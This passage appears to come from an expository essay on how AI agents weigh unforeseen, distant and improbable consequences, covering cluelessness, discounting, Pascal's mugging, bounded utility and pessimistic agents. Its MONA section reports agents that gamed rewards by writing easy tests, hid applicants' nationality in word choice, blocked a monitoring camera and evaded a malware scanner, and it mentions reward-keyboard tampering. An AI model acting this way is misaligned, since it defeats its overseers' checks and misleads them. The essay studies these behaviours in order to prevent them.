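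Mogensen applies this reasoning to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to Make-A-Wish, a charity that spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child. He assumes that a person prefers one option only if its expected value is higher under every probability function in their set. For someone who wants only to do the most good, the long-term effects of either donation matter far more than the immediate ones, but the evidence about the long-term effects is very weak. He concludes that such a person need not prefer either charity to the other.

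Mogensen admits that he cannot prove a rational person's probabilities must be so widely spread. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide a range of probabilities a given body of evidence supports, so he appeals to intuition and leaves the burden of proof with those who disagree. The result depends on how wide the range is. If the engineers could narrow E[u] to between −15 and +15, flooding would have the higher expected utility by at least 5 under every probability they considered, and they could choose it without claiming that the unforeseen effects cancel exactly.

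Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that imprecise credences are arbitrary in the same way as the single numbers they replace. An engineer who cannot justify an E[u] of exactly zero cannot easily justify a lower limit of exactly −50 either. Carr prefers to treat the problem as uncertainty about what one ought to believe, which brings back a kind of precise probability. Her objection is fair, but it doesn't show that unforeseen consequences cancel out, because a precise estimate of E[u] could be −25 as easily as zero.

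Greaves isn't sure how much complex cluelessness matters. People face conflicting, hard-to-weigh reasons when they choose a degree course or decide whether to give up caffeine, and so does a government deciding whether to go to war. Most people make these personal choices without much distress. She suggests that people who feel paralysed when they give to charity may be making too much of the problem, or that her three conditions don't identify its real source.

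### Consequences that nobody has imagined

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025), a researcher who writes about altruism and uncertainty, extends the problem to unawareness. He argues that people who try to benefit everyone, however distant, have only vaguely imagined many consequences of their actions and have not thought of others at all. He proposes an expected value that includes these gaps and argues that it cannot rank one strategy above another. The calculation uses every plausible way of assigning precise values to the vaguely imagined outcomes. Unless one strategy is better under all of them, ranking either above the other is unjustified.

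DiGiovanni set out the argument again in *Cluelessness* (June 2026). He starts from the premise that to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's good, a person needs a reason to think that an ideally rational version of themselves would give the first a higher expected value. He holds that people now understand the consequences of any two acts too coarsely to have such a reason. The conclusion applies only to this impartial standard, so people can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate.

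DiGiovanni rejects the claim that unknown considerations cancel out. He argues that when people discover a new consideration, they should also revise their view of what else they might be missing, which breaks the symmetry. For instance, an engineer who learns about salt should suspect that flooding has other effects on soil that she hasn't heard of.

The broken symmetry doesn't by itself show that the earlier estimate was wrong. Suppose an engineer expects to discover tomorrow either a benefit of 50 or a harm of 50, with equal probability. Her E[u] is correctly zero today, even though she knows it will change tomorrow. DiGiovanni's case therefore also depends on the claim that people have no grounds for treating the two kinds of discovery as equally likely. When Robi Rahman commented that information about a bias should simply lead to a better estimate, DiGiovanni answered that the information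 points in several directions and that its overall effect is ambiguous.

He also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who accepts the cancelling argument for "weird butterfly effects" such as changes in who will be born over thousands of years. MacAskill seems to be right about these, because they are cases of simple cluelessness, where each story about a good effect has an equally plausible counterpart about a bad one. His remark doesn't cover considerations that nobody has thought of, which may have no such counterpart.

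A 2026 reply, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, accepts that many questions about the long-term future are very difficult, but argues that it is premature to conclude that nobody could form a reasonable expectation about them, no matter how carefully they investigated. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate in the meantime or imply that the estimate should be zero.

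### Estimating what the model has missed

Engineers can sometimes estimate E[u] without identifying any of the effects that contribute to it. In a 2014 reply to Lenman, the philosopher Joanna Burch-Brown argued that statistics can show certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though the full results of a single act are unpredictable.

Suppose an agronomist reviews 100 earlier projects on similar farms and finds that flooding's advantage over drip irrigation was on average 35 less than its designers had predicted. The shortfall had a standard deviation of 60 across farms, so the average has a standard error of 60 / √100 = 6, and E[u] for such farms is very probably between −47 and −23. Flooding's foreseen lead of 20 is smaller than even the low end of the likely shortfall, 23, so the engineer should install drip even if nobody knows why flooding returns less than predicted.

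But if the agronomist's records stop after eight seasons, they won't show the salt damage that ruins a field after ten. The earlier cases must also resemble the new one. DiGiovanni therefore objects to relying on past successes when trying to improve the whole future, because whatever made a strategy work on a small scale may mislead people on a vastly larger one. Predicting results for a new farm from others in the same valley requires much less extrapolation.

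Steele and Stefánsson allow people to reason about the limits of their own awareness by including a catch-all possibility. If flooding has a probability p₁ of an unforeseen result worth v₁, and drip a probability p₂ of one worth v₂, then

E[u] = p₁v₁ − p₂v₂

The catch-all cancels out only if the product of its probability and utility is the same for both systems. If an unforeseen result would lower utility by 80 under either system, but has a probability of 0.30 with flooding and 0.05 with drip, E[u] is −24 + 4 = −20 and flooding loses its lead. An engineer who drops the catch-all is assuming that the products are equal, and she needs to justify that assumption as she would any other estimate.

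### When the symmetry is real

Mogensen repeats an example from the philosopher James M. Joyce in which a person knows almost nothing about a coin's bias but can still give a precise probability. Someone draws the coin at random from an urn. For every coin in the urn that lands black side up with probability β, another does so with probability 1 − β. The drawn coin might have any bias, but a person who knows the urn was filled this way can give black a probability of exactly one half, because each pair of coins averages (β + 1 − β) / 2.

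Butterfly effects are much like the urn. When a controller decides whether to open a valve at 6:00 or 6:01, either choice might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane decades later. For every chain that might follow from one choice, a matching chain might follow from the other, so the controller can reasonably ignore them all.

The effects of flooding and drip irrigation on soil have no such counterparts, because flooding covers the whole field with water and drip doesn't. There is also reason to expect E[u] to be negative, because the controller picked flooding for its high estimate, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find options whose harms the model omits. The engineer only needs E[u] to be above −20, not exactly zero, but her ignorance about salt isn't evidence even for that.

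## Leaving out distant and improbable consequences

Even a harm that the engineer foresaw and included in the model can have little or no effect on the controller's choice. Discounting gives less weight to harms that come later, and some decision rules ignore very unlikely harms.

### A known harm beyond the horizon

Suppose the controller knows that flooding brings ten harvests of 10 and then none. Its two values are

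flooding = 10 · (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ) and drip = 8 / (1 − γ)

Flooding is better whenever γ¹⁰ is below 0.2, which means whenever γ is below about 0.85.

| γ | Effective horizon, in seasons | Flooding | Drip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20.0 | 16 | Flooding |
| 0.8 | 5 | 44.6 | 40 | Flooding |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.1 | 80 | Drip |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95.6 | 800 | Drip |

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … . With discounting, a constant reward that lasts forever is worth as much as the same reward without discounting for 1/(1 − γ) steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.8, the horizon is five seasons, but the seasons after the fifth carry 33 percent of the total weight, and those after the tenth carry 11 percent.

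Very large losses can become negligible in the same way. At γ = 0.8, a loss of one million fifty seasons away counts for only about 14 today. A harm has to grow by 25 percent each season to keep a constant weight.

Discounting also makes an unforeseen harm look smaller. At γ = 0.8, the original controller, whose model omits salt, calculates an expected utility of 50 from flooding and gets 44.6. Its unexpected utility is −5.4, compared with −34.9 at γ = 0.9, although the field is equally barren in both cases.

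### Reasons for discounting and their limits

One reason to discount is that infinite sums are hard to compare. Without discounting, a system that earns 8 a season forever and one that earns 1 a season forever both have an infinite total. Designers could compare long-run averages instead, but a loss that lasts a thousand seasons and then stops doesn't change a long-run average.

Another reason to discount is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. If a farm has a 10 percent chance of closing each season, the chance that it is still open after t seasons is 0.9 to the power t. Its expected total reward without discounting then equals the return it would have at γ = 0.9 if it never closed. This justifies discounting the farm's harvests, but not harms that outlast the farm, such as salt left in the soil for the next owner.

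A shorter horizon also makes learning easier, because small errors have less time to add up. If a model overestimates every harvest by 0.5, it overestimates the return by 2.5 at γ = 0.8 and by 50 at γ = 0.99. But a shorter horizon doesn't make late harms matter less. An engineer who values the farm's future at γ = 0.99 might train the controller at γ = 0.8 to make learning easier. The controller would then choose flooding, which is worth 95.6 at γ = 0.99, compared with 800 for drip.

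### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted overseers

Some researchers shorten the horizon on purpose, as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to consider only the reward for its present step, which is the same as setting γ to zero. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward for each step, based on how much the overseer thinks it will help later. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of

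immediate reward + overseer's approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". On the farm, the immediate rewards are 10 for flooding and 8 for drip. An agronomist who knows about salt and discounts at 0.9 would value the later harvests at 55.1 for flooding and 72 for drip. The totals are 65.1 and 80, so the agent chooses drip without looking ahead.

The method targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early step earns little by itself but sets up a large reward later. An agent that ignores later rewards has no incentive to prepare such a hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, comparing their method with ordinary reinforcement learning:

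- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. With the new method it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't seen.
- A language model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its choice of words, and the short-sighted agent did not.
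- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view and push in two blocks.

An overseer can prevent a hack without recognising it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and learns to compress the files so that a scanner misses them. An overseer who has never thought of this trick would still see no reason to reward compression, so the agent wouldn't learn it.

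The overseer must predict which steps are useful and base approval on that prediction instead of on observed results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again found a way to signal nationality, through the summary's tone. In the strictest version of the method, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right more often, overseers judge how useful the step would be if the agent carried on.

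The method therefore relies on the overseer, rather than the agent, to foresee consequences. An agronomist who had never heard of salting would value the later harvests from flooding at 90, and the agent would flood the field. The method also doesn't prevent single steps that earn a high reward and turn out badly, and choosing to flood is a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

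Training an agent this way also reduces its performance, because the agent is unlikely to discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand, such as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

A learned overseer may not guide an agent well enough for it to complete the task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the grid world with the camera. In the original data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of runs, while the short-sighted agent with perfect approval never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained classifier's predictions. The best resulting agent never hacked either, but it completed the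 task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. The low score may reflect too little training, since this agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

### How improbable stakes take over the sum

An engineer who wanted to leave nothing out might add every conceivable disaster to the controller's model, each with a tiny probability. A disaster with a loss of 10¹⁵ and a probability of 10⁻¹² would lower a system's expected value by 1,000, ten times the most flooding could earn. The choice of irrigation system would then depend almost entirely on guesses about these disasters.

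Yudkowsky called the general problem Pascal's mugging. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 10¹⁸ happy days. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie. But if he gives the promise even one chance in 10¹⁵, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, and he should hand over the wallet. If he gives it a smaller chance, the mugger can promise more.

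Pascal is safe if his doubts grow at least as fast as the promised payoffs. An agent like AIXI, which gives more prior probability to hypotheses with shorter programs, has no such protection. A program needs only a few more symbols to describe 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ days than to describe 10¹⁸ days, so the prior probability falls by a modest factor while the payoff grows enormously.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a solution within standard decision theory, which they call "many muggers". They argue that Pascal might also gain an enormous reward by keeping his wallet, from some benefactor he doesn't know about. This is the cancelling argument again, and it requires the two chances to match very closely. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances cancelled exactly in every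 case. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them would determine which choice has the higher expected utility.

### De Blanc's theorem

If an agent considers every computable world, enormous stakes can stop its expected-utility sums from converging, leaving it with no expected utilities to compare. The St Petersburg game is a simpler example of a sum that doesn't converge. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if this happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, ...), so the total grows without limit.

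De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proved that an agent of this kind faces such sums whatever it does. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a lower bound for each probability, such as 2⁻ⁱ for the environment that program number i generates. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and for any chosen level of utility, a program can find perceptions that exceed it.

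The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n computer programs outputs. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers a utility of at least B(n). The environment's probability may be tiny, but it is at least 1/f(n) for some computable function f. Whenever B(n) is at least f(n),

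probability × utility ≥ (1 / f(n)) · B(n) ≥ 1

This happens infinitely often, so the sum contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot settle on a finite value.

If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot judge any policy better than another. More experience doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem are consistent with everything the agent has observed.

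De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including using a smaller set of hypotheses and making utility depend on something other than perceptions. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest. Discounted agents with capped rewards already have bounded utility. If no harvest can earn more than 10 and γ is 0.9, no return can exceed 100, and a promise with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ can add at most 10⁻¹³ to the irrigation controller's expected utility.

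### What a bound on utility costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that any way of resisting tiny probabilities of enormous gains has unwelcome consequences. You are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one for 10 years that works with a probability of only 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹.

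There are three ways to respond. Under a "reckless" theory, the agent accepts every swap. Under a "timid" theory, the agent refuses at some point, even though the next prize is vastly larger and almost as likely. The third is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. An expected-utility maximiser avoids recklessness only if its utility has an upper bound.

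Where to put the bound is a difficult choice. Barrett imagines a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research that has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research wins on the expected number of lives, by a billion to a thousand, but he thinks the donor should save the thousand. Suppose the donor's utility is

u(n) = n / (n + K)

where n is the number of happy lives in the world. It rises towards 1 without reaching it, and K is the number of lives at which it is halfway there. The world has ten billion lives to begin with. If K is also ten billion, saving the thousand adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to expected utility and the research adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the donor saves the thousand. If K is 10³⁰, the research adds about a million times as much as saving the thousand, and the bound gives no protection.

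A low K causes problems when the world is already very good. Suppose K is ten billion and distant galaxies almost certainly contain 10⁴⁰ happy lives, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that they are empty and only one happy life exists anywhere. One act would add 10⁶⁰ lives if the galaxies are full, and another would add a single life if they are empty. The first raises expected utility by about 10⁻³⁰ and the second by about 10⁻²⁸, so the donor should choose a tiny chance of one extra life over a near-certainty of 10⁶⁰. Barrett gives a case of this form and calls the result worse than fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas also find it strange that the value of helping people here should depend on how many people live in remote galaxies.

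A lower bound on utility causes a related problem for harms. If the irrigation controller's reward can't fall below zero, a barren field and a poisoned valley both give it a reward of zero, so it has no reason to prefer the barren field. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become any less bad.

### A cut-off that depends on the list

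An agent could ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, rather than limit its utilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Nobody has found a natural place to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, while the philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

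A more basic difficulty is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the controller discounts at γ = 0.9 and gives salt damage a probability of 60 percent. Flooding is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 65.1 = 79.1, and the controller chooses drip. Now suppose its model distinguishes 100 types of salty soil, each with a probability of 0.6 percent. If the controller ignores every outcome below 1 percent, it drops all 100. The only outcome left is a healthy field, so it values flooding at 100 and chooses it, despite the 60 percent chance of salt damage.

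The controller could treat outcomes with equal utility as one outcome. This helps if all the soil types lead to exactly the same loss, but not if the losses differ slightly. In an example from Pruss (2022), a game pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is 998 dollars, there are 1,000 equally likely results, with an average of 498.50 dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a probability of only 0.1 percent, which is below the cut-off, so all of them are left out.

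Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, "tail discounting", which ignores only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. With a 1 percent threshold, the controller sets aside the worst 1 percent and the best 1 percent of the probability and averages the rest, using the ends only to break ties. Splitting salty soil into types no longer matters, because the types together still make up 60 percent of the probability. Flooding averages about 79.0, and the controller chooses drip.

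Tail discounting still ignores some harms that matter. Suppose flooding a healthy field has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a landslide that costs 10,000. The expected loss is 50, which should make drip irrigation the better choice, but the controller ignores the landslide risk and floods the field. If a company installs the same controller on 200 farms with independent risks, the chance of at least one landslide is 63 percent. The company would count that risk if it evaluated all the farms as one decision, but each controller ignores the risk on its own farm.

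The rule can also count consequences that its defenders want to leave out. In another of Barrett's examples, a future with 10²⁷ lives already has a 1 percent chance of happening, whatever the donor does, and the research would add 10⁻¹⁸ to that chance. Because a 1 percent chance is too large to ignore, the tiny addition counts, and under the rule the donor should fund the research after all. Barrett is most attracted to a version that ignores tiny probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, however likely the outcome already was.

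### The dispute over ignoring small risks

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that an outcome with high enough stakes matters, however small its probability. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, applies this view to harms as well as benefits, so that however bad an outcome is, a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible disaster is worse.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives a strong argument against always ignoring small differences in probability. Suppose an agent will always accept a 1 percent chance of a large loss in return for a small gain in all other cases. There are 100 equally likely states of the world, and the agent starts with a payoff of 101 in every state. The first trade lowers the payoff in state 1 by 100 and raises it by 1 in the other 99 states. The second trade does the same for state 2, and so on. After 100 trades, the agent has a payoff of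 100 in every state, which is 1 less than it started with.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … | State 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 101 | 101 | 101 | … | 101 |
| After 1 trade | 1 | 102 | 102 | … | 102 |
| After 2 trades | 2 | 2 | 103 | … | 103 |
| After 100 trades | 100 | 100 | 100 | … | 100 |

The agent accepts every trade because each is 99 percent likely to leave it better off. It starts with 101 for certain and, after the hundredth trade, has 100 for certain. It therefore prefers each prospect to the one before and also prefers the first to the last.

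Tarsney proves that any view that always ignores small shifts in probability runs into such a circle, unless there is a best possible outcome or the agent sometimes fails to prefer a guaranteed better outcome to a guaranteed worse one. Tail discounting and bounded utility avoid the circle only because they sometimes give weight to small shifts. For instance, a bounded-utility agent that expects a very good future may give up a guaranteed benefit to slightly reduce a small risk of human extinction. Tarsney doesn't conclude that everyone should be a fanatic, but suggests that an agent may have no preference in some of these choices, as long as its past choices constrain its later ones.

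Lundgren and Stefánsson reject thresholds altogether in *Against the de minimis principle* (2020). They argue that any such rule either requires people to ignore risks they shouldn't, even the certain death of a person, or can't be applied by people with ordinary limits on their information and reasoning. The case of the 200 farms supports the first half of this argument, since a cut-off that seems harmless for one farm makes a landslide likely somewhere among the 200.

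Martin Smith replies to criticism of his theory in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. He defends a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Salt damage on a flooded field is a normal result of evaporation, and dividing that outcome into 100 cases by soil type doesn't make any of them less normal. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are listed, but judging what is normal requires knowing how the harm comes about.

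A more modest approach compares whole distributions of outcomes. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes an alternative to expected-value reasoning based on stochastic dominance. An option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some level. Handing over the wallet doesn't dominate keeping it, because it lowers Pascal's chance of having at least a wallet's worth of money, so the rule permits him to refuse. But if salt has a probability of 60 percent, neither irrigation system dominates the other, because flooding has a better chance of reaching 100 and drip has a better chance of reaching 80. The controller therefore can't use the rule to choose between them on the farm's return alone.

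For AI agents, the main practical worry is that someone could exploit them with extravagant promises or threats. *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes a threshold below which an agent would treat probabilities as negligible. This can prevent such exploitation, but the designer must also decide how the agent should group outcomes and repeated choices, or the agent will ignore common harms along with absurd promises.

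### Surprises that stay in the world

Each device changes what the agent counts, and the harms it leaves out can still occur.

| Device | What drops out of the sum | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Most of the weight of late harms, foreseen or not | The soil fails after ten seasons and stays barren for the next owner |
| Short-sighted training with approval | Later rewards that would motivate a hidden plan | A step that the overseer wrongly expects to be useful does harm |
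| Bounded utility | Differences between outcomes at or near the bound | A poisoned valley, which counts no more than a barren field |
| Probability cut-off | Outcomes that the agent's list makes rare | Landslides at their true frequency, and common harms split into rare types |

Of these devices, only approval from an overseer who already knew about salt would have made the original controller choose drip. The controller's model assigns no probability to salt, so there is nothing for a cut-off to remove or a bound to limit. A lower discount factor would only have made flooding the right choice by the controller's own standard, and flooding would have left the same salt in the soil.

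## Choosing cautiously without a list of bad outcomes

An engineer who has never heard of salting can't add it to the controller's model, but she can give the controller a decision rule that allows for errors in the model. Under some of these rules, the agent plans for the worst case about how the world works or what the designer wants. Others penalise the agent for the changes it causes, or forbid certain acts whatever their benefits.

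### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a large set of world-models. Each world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far, and the agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step the agent does three things:

1. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
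2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected return in any of the models it kept.
3. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In symbols, it picks the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over kept models ν of V(π, ν)]

where V(π, ν) is the expected return of π if ν is true.

Suppose an irrigation controller has three world-models. In the first (60 percent probability), the soil is healthy. In the second (30 percent), the groundwater is salty. In the third (10 percent), silt clogs the drip pipes and cuts their return to 40.

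| β | Models kept | Worst case for flooding | Worst case for drip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Healthy | 100 | 80 | Flooding |
| 0.8 | Healthy, salty | 65.1 | 80 | Drip |
| 0.95 | All three | 65.1 | 40 | Flooding |

An expected-utility maximiser would choose flooding, which has an expected utility of 89.5, over drip, which has 76. A moderately pessimistic controller chooses drip, but a more pessimistic one chooses flooding again, because its worst case for drip includes the clogged pipes. More pessimism therefore doesn't always make the agent safer. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

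A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor it can ask. To decide whether to ask, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate what the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, suppose values range from 0 to 1, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the agent's own worst case is 0.5. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15 percent chance of asking. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero for every policy.

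Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened before, such as somebody flooding a field. It limits the probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause E for the first time:

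P(agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the prior probability of the world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of imaginary hell, but here it makes the agent careful.

As with that prior, no evidence can make the hell model less probable relative to the true one until E happens. As long as the agent keeps the hell model in its set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

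The protection fails only if the hell model's probability drops so low that the agent leaves it out. An unlucky run of observations can lower that probability for a while by favouring false models, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. So if 1 − β is a hundredth of w(E), the agent respects the precedent with at least 99 percent probability.

The hell model only needs to predict that rewards stop once somebody floods a field. It doesn't need to contain salt, or any other reason why flooding might be harmful. The agent can therefore avoid a harm without knowing how it would come about, even if the designers couldn't define the harm and nobody would recognise it immediately. If the mentor would never cause E either, E will probably never happen.

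Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism could also discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward in the first model but not in the second, so its worst-case reward is low. They think this kind of argument needs more rigour before anyone relies on it.

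### What the theorem requires

The guarantee needs β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose each extra bit in a world-model's description halves its prior probability, and describing E and the hell that follows takes 20 extra bits. The hell model is then about a million times less probable than the true one. Even if the agent starts out almost certain of the true model, β has to be about 0.99999999 for the 99 percent guarantee. At β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the hell model has a prior probability above 5 percent. Letting the mentor make all the choices for a long initial period would raise the true model's probability, but it wouldn't change the million-to-one ratio.

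Raising β also makes the agent consider stranger models. Every action is unprecedented in some respect, if only because nobody has acted at that exact moment before. If the agent keeps a model in which all rewards stop at noon tomorrow, every policy has a worst-case value of zero at noon, and the agent has to ask for help. The next reward rules out that model, but there may be a similar one for one o'clock. These requests eventually become rare, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

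The agent's hypotheses must include the true world-model, and its models of the mentor must include the mentor's true policy. The hypotheses must also include every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and a program must be able to detect E within related limits. A set this large makes the calculation intractable, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefit. An approximation could lose the benefit if it had no hell model among its hypotheses, as with the original irrigation controller, which models only water and yields.

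A precedent also doesn't make an action safe. If the agronomist floods one field, flooding has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent flooding others during the ten seasons before the salt appears. Like the guarantees for asking for help, this one makes the agent no safer than its mentor.

### Hypotheses that stop partway

Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses don't predict a whole future. One might predict the first harvest and then run forever without producing another prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study how an agent should value a future like this. If ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x, the missing probability after x is

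L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa)

where the sum covers every possible next symbol a. The agent can't simply discard the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these two quantities tend to match. They propose interpreting it as ignorance instead, meaning that the hypothesis doesn't predict what happens next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one member for each way of assigning the missing probability.

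For example, suppose a hypothesis gives a farm a 50 percent chance of a return of 100 and a 30 percent chance of a return of 60. In the remaining 20 percent, it predicts a first harvest of 10 and makes no predictions after that. If we interpret the missing predictions as death, the farm ends with the 10 it has earned, so its expected return is 50 + 18 + 2 = 70.

Under the second reading, the agent can use the Choquet integral, which for utilities of zero or more is

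∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards

For each level b, the integral counts only the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least b. If no harvest can be negative, the return is certain to reach 10. It reaches 60 with a probability of at least 0.8 and 100 with a probability of at least 0.5. The integral is therefore 10 × 1 + 50 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 70. In general, it equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set, so maximising it is another worst-case rule.

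The two readings agree here because the worst possible continuation is a series of zero rewards, which is worth the same as death. They can disagree when zero is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with a 50 percent risk of dying before receiving it. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent treats the missing probability as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it treats the missing probability as ignorance, it assumes that it receives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every missing step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the pessimistic agent prefers it, because a worst-case rule only guards against outcomes the agent can represent, and the worst of those here is a reward of 1 at every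 step.

The Choquet integral has a technical advantage, since a program can approximate it from below in cases where it can't do so under the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore hypotheses that have stopped and scale up the rest, which would give (50 + 18) / 0.8 = 85 in the farm example. They leave open whether some rule of this kind has a good philosophical justification.

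### Robust decision processes

Worst-case reasoning also applies to agents with complete but unreliable models. A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a set of possible ones. Whenever the agent acts, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probability in the set that is worst for the agent.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain that researchers usually centre these sets on a simulator. If the simulator gives drought a probability of 10 percent, for instance, the set might run from 5 to 15 percent. A controller trained this way can cope with a somewhat drier climate, but not with salty soil if the simulator has no state for it. Cohen and Hutter object that such methods also require the agent to know every transition about equally well. To gain that knowledge, it would have to visit the failures it is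 supposed to avoid.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates sets of probabilities with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a bet that pays 100 dollars on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because it would make the red and black bets on the second urn worth 100 dollars together, the same as on the first. If someone uses every probability of red from 40 to 60 percent and values each bet at its lowest expected payout, both bets on the second urn are worth 40 dollars.

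Worst-case valuation also avoids the stalemate in the arguments about cluelessness, because comparing worst cases always yields either a ranking or a tie.

Appel and Kosoy let the agent learn directly from the real world. Each of its hypotheses links an action to a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The actual distribution can be any member of that set at each step, and it can depend on what the agent did before. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for its own movements but only a broad range for how people will react. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set it gives, so it doesn't need to describe people exactly.

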